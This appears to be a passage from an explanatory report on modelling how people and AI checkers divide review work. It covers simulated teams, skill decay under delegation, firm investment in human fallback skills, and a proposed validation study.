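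### Simulating the people as well

Researchers can also use programs to simulate the people, which lets them compare many divisions of work cheaply. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes simulated teams of people and AI agents that share a workspace. The researchers gave some teams methods that help human teams, such as assigning responsibilities, keeping track of who knows what, and reviewing work in a set way. These methods changed how the teams coordinated. *Synthetic TLX* (2026) uses simulated agents to forecast workload.

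A simulation needs a description of the task, the people and the rules for working together. Its main limit is that simulated people may differ from real ones in the ways that matter most. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* warns that simulated people may vary too little in strategy and in how readily they take the initiative. It recommends using simulation to choose which ideas to test in experiments with real people.

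The company could first check whether a simulator reproduces a known result, such as how often the company's own engineers overlook a fault when the checker has marked nothing. If the simulated engineers read every line with the same care all day, the simulator will make the advisory arrangement look safer than it is. If language models simulate the engineers, the check should use unpublished results, since published experiments may be in the models' training data.

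### Predicting awareness from body signals

The models above predict what a typical person will do. Body signals might show whether a particular person is following events at a given moment, so that a system could give a warning or delay a handover. *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals* (Smith, Endsley and Clark, 2025) tested this with 31 people who did simulated flight tasks for 24 minutes. Sensors recorded their brain activity in two ways, as well as their eyes, heart, breathing and skin. The simulation stopped 12 times, and each time the participant answered 18 yes-or-no questions that tested situation awareness.

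The researchers fitted equations to four fifths of the data and used them to predict the awareness scores in the rest. They measured success by Q², the share of the variation in those scores that a model accounts for. A perfect model has a Q² of 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average has a Q² of 0.

| Awareness of | One equation for all sensors | Separate predictions for each sensor, combined |
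|---|---|---|
| What is happening | 0.14 | 0.21 |
| What it means | 0.00 | 0.29 |
| What comes next | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Total | 0.36 | 0.41 |

The signals contain some information about the scores. When the researchers shuffled the scores so that they no longer matched the signals, none of 50 attempts predicted them as well. Brain waves and eye movements were the most useful signals, and together they predicted the total score about as well as all six sensors did.

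These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on someone new. Every participant's data was used for both fitting and testing, so the equations could reflect patterns specific to that person. Each score was also an average over three neighbouring trials, so a score in the test data could share two of its three trials with a score in the fitting data. Smith and colleagues say that the predictions may not yet be good enough to act on during real work. An office would also have to persuade engineers to wear electrodes. Asking an engineer two questions about the current release would be easier and more direct.

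### When a skill needs refreshing

A forgetting curve predicts how much of a skill a person retains after a period without practice. It uses a starting score, at least one later score and a minimum standard to forecast the date the person will fall below that standard.

The shape of the curve matters a great deal. Psychologists have described forgetting both as a steady percentage loss and as a loss that slows down over time. Suppose, with invented figures, that an engineer keeps 90 per cent of a skill after one month without practice. Both curves can fit this result exactly, but they give very different forecasts:

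| Share of the original skill | Steady percentage loss | Loss that slows down |
|---|---|---|
| After 1 month | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| After 6 months | 53 per cent | 74 per cent |
| After 12 months | 28 per cent | 68 per cent |
| Time until it reaches 75 per cent | 2.7 months | 5.6 months |

A company that chose the wrong curve would schedule the refresher three months too early or too late. A second test at six months would do much to show which curve is right. The earlier calculation of how much practice to keep assumes steady loss, so if skill fades more slowly, a team would need less of it in reserve for a long outage.

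*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) points out that equations of learning and forgetting usually take the amount of practice as given. But a company decides how much work to give its staff, and people decide how much of their own work to hand over to AI. Two recent models are attempts to explain those decisions.

### A firm that invests in its fallback

*Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm whose AI outperforms a worker when it works but sometimes fails. In each of two periods, the firm chooses how much to involve the worker. More involvement lowers output now but builds skill that the firm may need later if the AI fails.

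The worker's skill changes by

(1 − *f*) × [*h*(*Lf* + *e*) − *e*] × (*a* − *s*)

where *f* is the chance that the AI fails, *h* is the worker's involvement from 0 to 1, *L* is the rate of learning, *e* is the rate of erosion, and *a* and *s* are the skill of the AI and the worker. Skill stays the same when *h* = *e* ÷ (*Lf* + *e*), and falls when the worker is less involved than that.

With the rates Singh and colleagues use in one illustration (*L* = 0.5 and *e* = 0.3), the worker needs 57 per cent involvement to keep a skill if the AI fails 45 per cent of the time. The required involvement rises to 75 per cent if the AI fails 20 per cent of the time, and to 97 per cent if it fails 2 per cent of the time, as the example company's checker does. A more reliable AI therefore makes a skill harder to keep, although the worker needs it less often.

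This result depends on the assumption that people learn most from an AI that usually works but sometimes fails. Singh and colleagues also consider other assumptions. If people instead learn whenever they work with a functioning AI, the researchers' general formula gives a requirement of 37.5 per cent with these rates, however reliable the AI is. The customer support agents described earlier appear to have learned from an AI that was working, which fits this assumption better. A company would have to find out how its own staff learn before using either number.

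The model also predicts which workers a firm will involve. If workers can't leave, the firm involves the least skilled workers most, because they have the most to learn and it costs least to bring them up to a useful standard. If workers can leave, they will prefer a job that builds their skills. The firm may then concentrate on its more skilled workers, who gain more in the labour market from further improvement. It may also invest less overall if workers give little thought to how much they would learn, because some of the skill it builds will benefit other employers.

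These results follow mathematically from the model's assumptions, not from observations of firms. The main analysis assumes that rival employers pay the same wage for the same skill, and that workers at or above the AI's level lose nothing by not practising. The second assumption poorly fits the company's senior engineers, who may need practice because they are better than the checker at some kinds of change. For a manager, the model is less useful for calculating a training budget than as a warning that reliability and capability have different effects.

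### Reliance that reinforces itself

Huang and Vishnoi model a person who repeatedly chooses between doing a task and giving it to an AI. The model tracks the person's skill, *s*, and the share of tasks delegated, *p*. Both range from 0 to 1, and a skill of 1 is the best possible performance.

In words, skill grows with practice on the tasks the person keeps and decays in proportion to the tasks they delegate. In symbols:

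rate of change of skill = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − *dps*]

Here *d* sets how strongly skill decays. The first term in the square brackets is the gain from practice, which shrinks as the person approaches perfection. The second is the loss from delegating. The factor *s*(1 − *s*) keeps skill between 0 and 1.

The second equation describes reliance. People delegate more when the AI makes smaller errors than they do, and less when it makes larger ones:

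rate of change of reliance = *rp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

*a* is the AI's skill, and *r* sets how fast people change their habits. The two squares measure the errors of the person and the AI.

If a rule fixes the share of work that people delegate, only the first equation matters. Skill then settles where practice and decay balance, at (1 − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p* + *dp*). With the model's default decay setting of 2, the results are:

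| Share delegated | Skill settles at |
|---|---|
| 20 per cent | 0.67 |
| 50 per cent | 0.33 |
| 80 per cent | 0.11 |

Two people under the same rule end up with the same skill, however good they were at the start. Nobody has matched the model's scale to detection rates, so a skill of 0.11 doesn't mean that an engineer would catch 11 per cent of faults.

If people can choose how much to delegate, small initial differences can grow. Suppose two engineers both have a skill of 0.5, the same as the AI's. One delegates 30 per cent of tasks, so the practice term is 0.35, the decay term is 0.30, and skill rises. This engineer is now better than the AI and delegates less, which raises skill further. The other delegates 40 per cent, so the practice term is 0.30, the decay term is 0.40, and skill falls. The AI is now better than this engineer, who delegates more and loses more skill. Eventually the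 first engineer has full skill and delegates nothing, while the second has no skill and delegates everything. With a starting skill of 0.5, the threshold between these outcomes is delegating one third of tasks.

A better AI moves that line. If the AI's skill were 0.8 instead of 0.5, the engineer who delegates 30 per cent would also end up delegating everything. One remedy in the model is to require extra effort for each delegated task, such as filling in a short form. Extra effort of 0.21 on the model's scale makes an AI with a skill of 0.8 only as tempting as one with a skill of 0.5, and the engineer recovers.

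Huang and Vishnoi also prove that using the AI can improve a person's performance at first but later leave them performing worse than if they had never used it. But the comparison favours unaided practice, because in their model anyone who practises long enough becomes perfect and overtakes any AI. In a job where the AI is better than people will ever be, the early gain might never turn into a loss as long as the AI keeps working.

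The model isn't calibrated to real data. Huang and Vishnoi show how to estimate its settings from records of repeated tasks, but their only example uses made-up data, and they describe the model as a guide to patterns rather than quantities. The two end states still appear in most of the variations they tried, such as letting people learn a little from the AI's work. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one choice of equation, though this isn't evidence that people behave this way.

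The version with fixed delegation may not fit the example company, even though the company decides how much its engineers delegate. A manager who hands the AI a few more types of change each quarter because it keeps outperforming the engineers creates the same feedback as engineers who choose to rely on it more. The monthly comparison between engineers and AI would then drive the decline.

### Joining the short term and the long term

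The short-term models treat a person's skill as fixed, and the long-term ones leave out how busy people are when the AI fails. These omissions matter because a less skilled person is both slower and less accurate. The table shows an invented forecast for four engineers who lose skill under the delegated arrangement and then face a one-day outage with 200 changes and 4 serious faults:

| Time under delegation | Minutes per change | Changes reviewed | Detection rate in those changes | Faults caught |
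|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 18 | 106 | 75 per cent | 1.6 |
| 6 months | 21.5 | 89 | 55 per cent | 1.0 |
| 12 months | 25 | 76 | 40 per cent | 0.6 |

A model of skill alone would predict that the number of faults caught falls by 47 per cent, from 75 to 40. In this example the number actually falls by 62 per cent, because the team also gets through fewer changes. A useful joint model would include effects in both directions, since a long outage also gives engineers practice.

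Frequent updates to the AI cause another problem. Huang and Vishnoi include a version in which the AI's skill rises smoothly, so the dividing line may move past a person who was on the safe side of it. Real updates arrive in steps and can make an AI better on average but worse at one type of task. The model represents the AI's skill by its average error, which can be the same for a checker that is slightly weak everywhere and one that is excellent except on billing changes. Engineers would need different skills to back up those two checkers.

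Broad reviews of automation research can suggest what a joint model should include. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (Vu, Haase and colleagues, 2025) draws on 52 papers to map how factors such as trust, workload and skill decay influence one another. The map doesn't give the size of any influence, so it can't produce a forecast by itself.

None of the models described here covers both time scales as well as frequent updates, and none has passed a test in a workplace it was not fitted to. For now, the company can put its own measurements into the simple calculations of staffing and missed faults, and use an attention model when it designs alerts. The long-term models give it a reason to test skills regularly, but it should not use them in place of the tests.

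### Whether anyone can predict complex work

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that models of this kind can guide the design of complex work. They quote a 1985 warning that methods for dividing work between people and machines would need large amounts of data on human performance, which did not exist and probably never would. More than 30 years later, they consider the warning correct. They also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and are essentially unpredictable. They accept that predictions based on levels of automation may be valid for simple work, but for complex work they prefer to build prototypes, test them with people in realistic conditions, and draw general lessons from the results.

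Their objection is persuasive against a general table that gives the effect of each level of automation in any workplace. It applies particularly to the third NASA tool, since the degree of automation is one of its main inputs. It is less persuasive against a forecast for one team based on that team's own records. Software companies already record who approved each change and when, so some of the missing data now takes almost no extra work to collect. Measuring the rest, especially how people perform unaided, requires tests.

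Even in complex work, some quantities are easier to predict than others. The company can predict its engineers' load during an outage well enough to rule out some staffing plans, although nobody can predict which fault will go unnoticed during a disruption that nobody has imagined. Prototypes and models also support each other, because each realistic trial produces data for testing forecasts.

A model would fully answer Jamieson and Skraaning's doubt if it predicted how professionals perform in real work better than a simple guess does. Until one does, their doubt is a good reason not to rely on a model alone when choosing how to divide safety-critical work.

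### What a validation study would need

A study could settle much of this by asking modellers to write down their forecasts before anyone collects the results. The minimum data for each team would be:

| Data | When |
|---|---|
| Who decided on each change, how long it took, and which version of the AI was in use | Every change |
| Each engineer's results without AI on 8 faulty and 12 sound changes | Before the study, then every three months for at least a year |
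| The AI's results on the same changes, by type of fault | Every three months and after each update |
| Time to notice a failure, workload and faults missed | Two unannounced drills a year |

The researchers have to choose the test changes at random. Huang and Vishnoi warn that if people pick which tasks to do alone, their results on those tasks don't measure their skill. The researchers should also randomly assign teams to arrangements.

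For each team, a model would then have to forecast:

1. the share of serious faults the team will catch in three months' time with the AI working;
2. its detection and false alarm rates without AI after six and twelve months;
3. how long it will take to notice a failure in the next drill, how heavy its workload will be, and how many faults it will miss;
4. how much it will delegate after a year, if it is free to choose;
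5. how the next update of the AI will change each of these, before the team starts using it.

Each forecast needs a range as well as a single number. If a modeller gives 90 per cent ranges, about nine in ten of them should contain the actual result. A model that predicts only that performance will get worse is too vague to test.

The forecasts should also be compared with two simple guesses: that nothing will change from the last test, and that every team will change by the average amount seen so far. A model is worth using only if it predicts more accurately than both.

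One company with ten reviewers is too small to run this study. The modellers might fit their models to 20 teams and forecast the results of 20 others, preferably at different companies. A model no better than a simple guess would come closer than the guess to the true result in 15 or more of the 20 new teams only about 2 per cent of the time. A model that is closer in four teams out of five in the long run would do so about 80 per cent of the time. With ten engineers per team, the study would involve 400 people, far fewer than the trial of an AI assistant in 66 firms described earlier.

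The same study could test whether reliance has two end states. The researchers would choose engineers who are free to delegate and whom the model places just past the point where it predicts a drift to full reliance. They would randomly assign half to work without AI for eight weeks, then let everyone choose again how much to delegate. If skill and reliance have a single end state, the two groups should gradually become alike. If there are two, some of the engineers who practised should keep moving away from the others long after the eight weeks.
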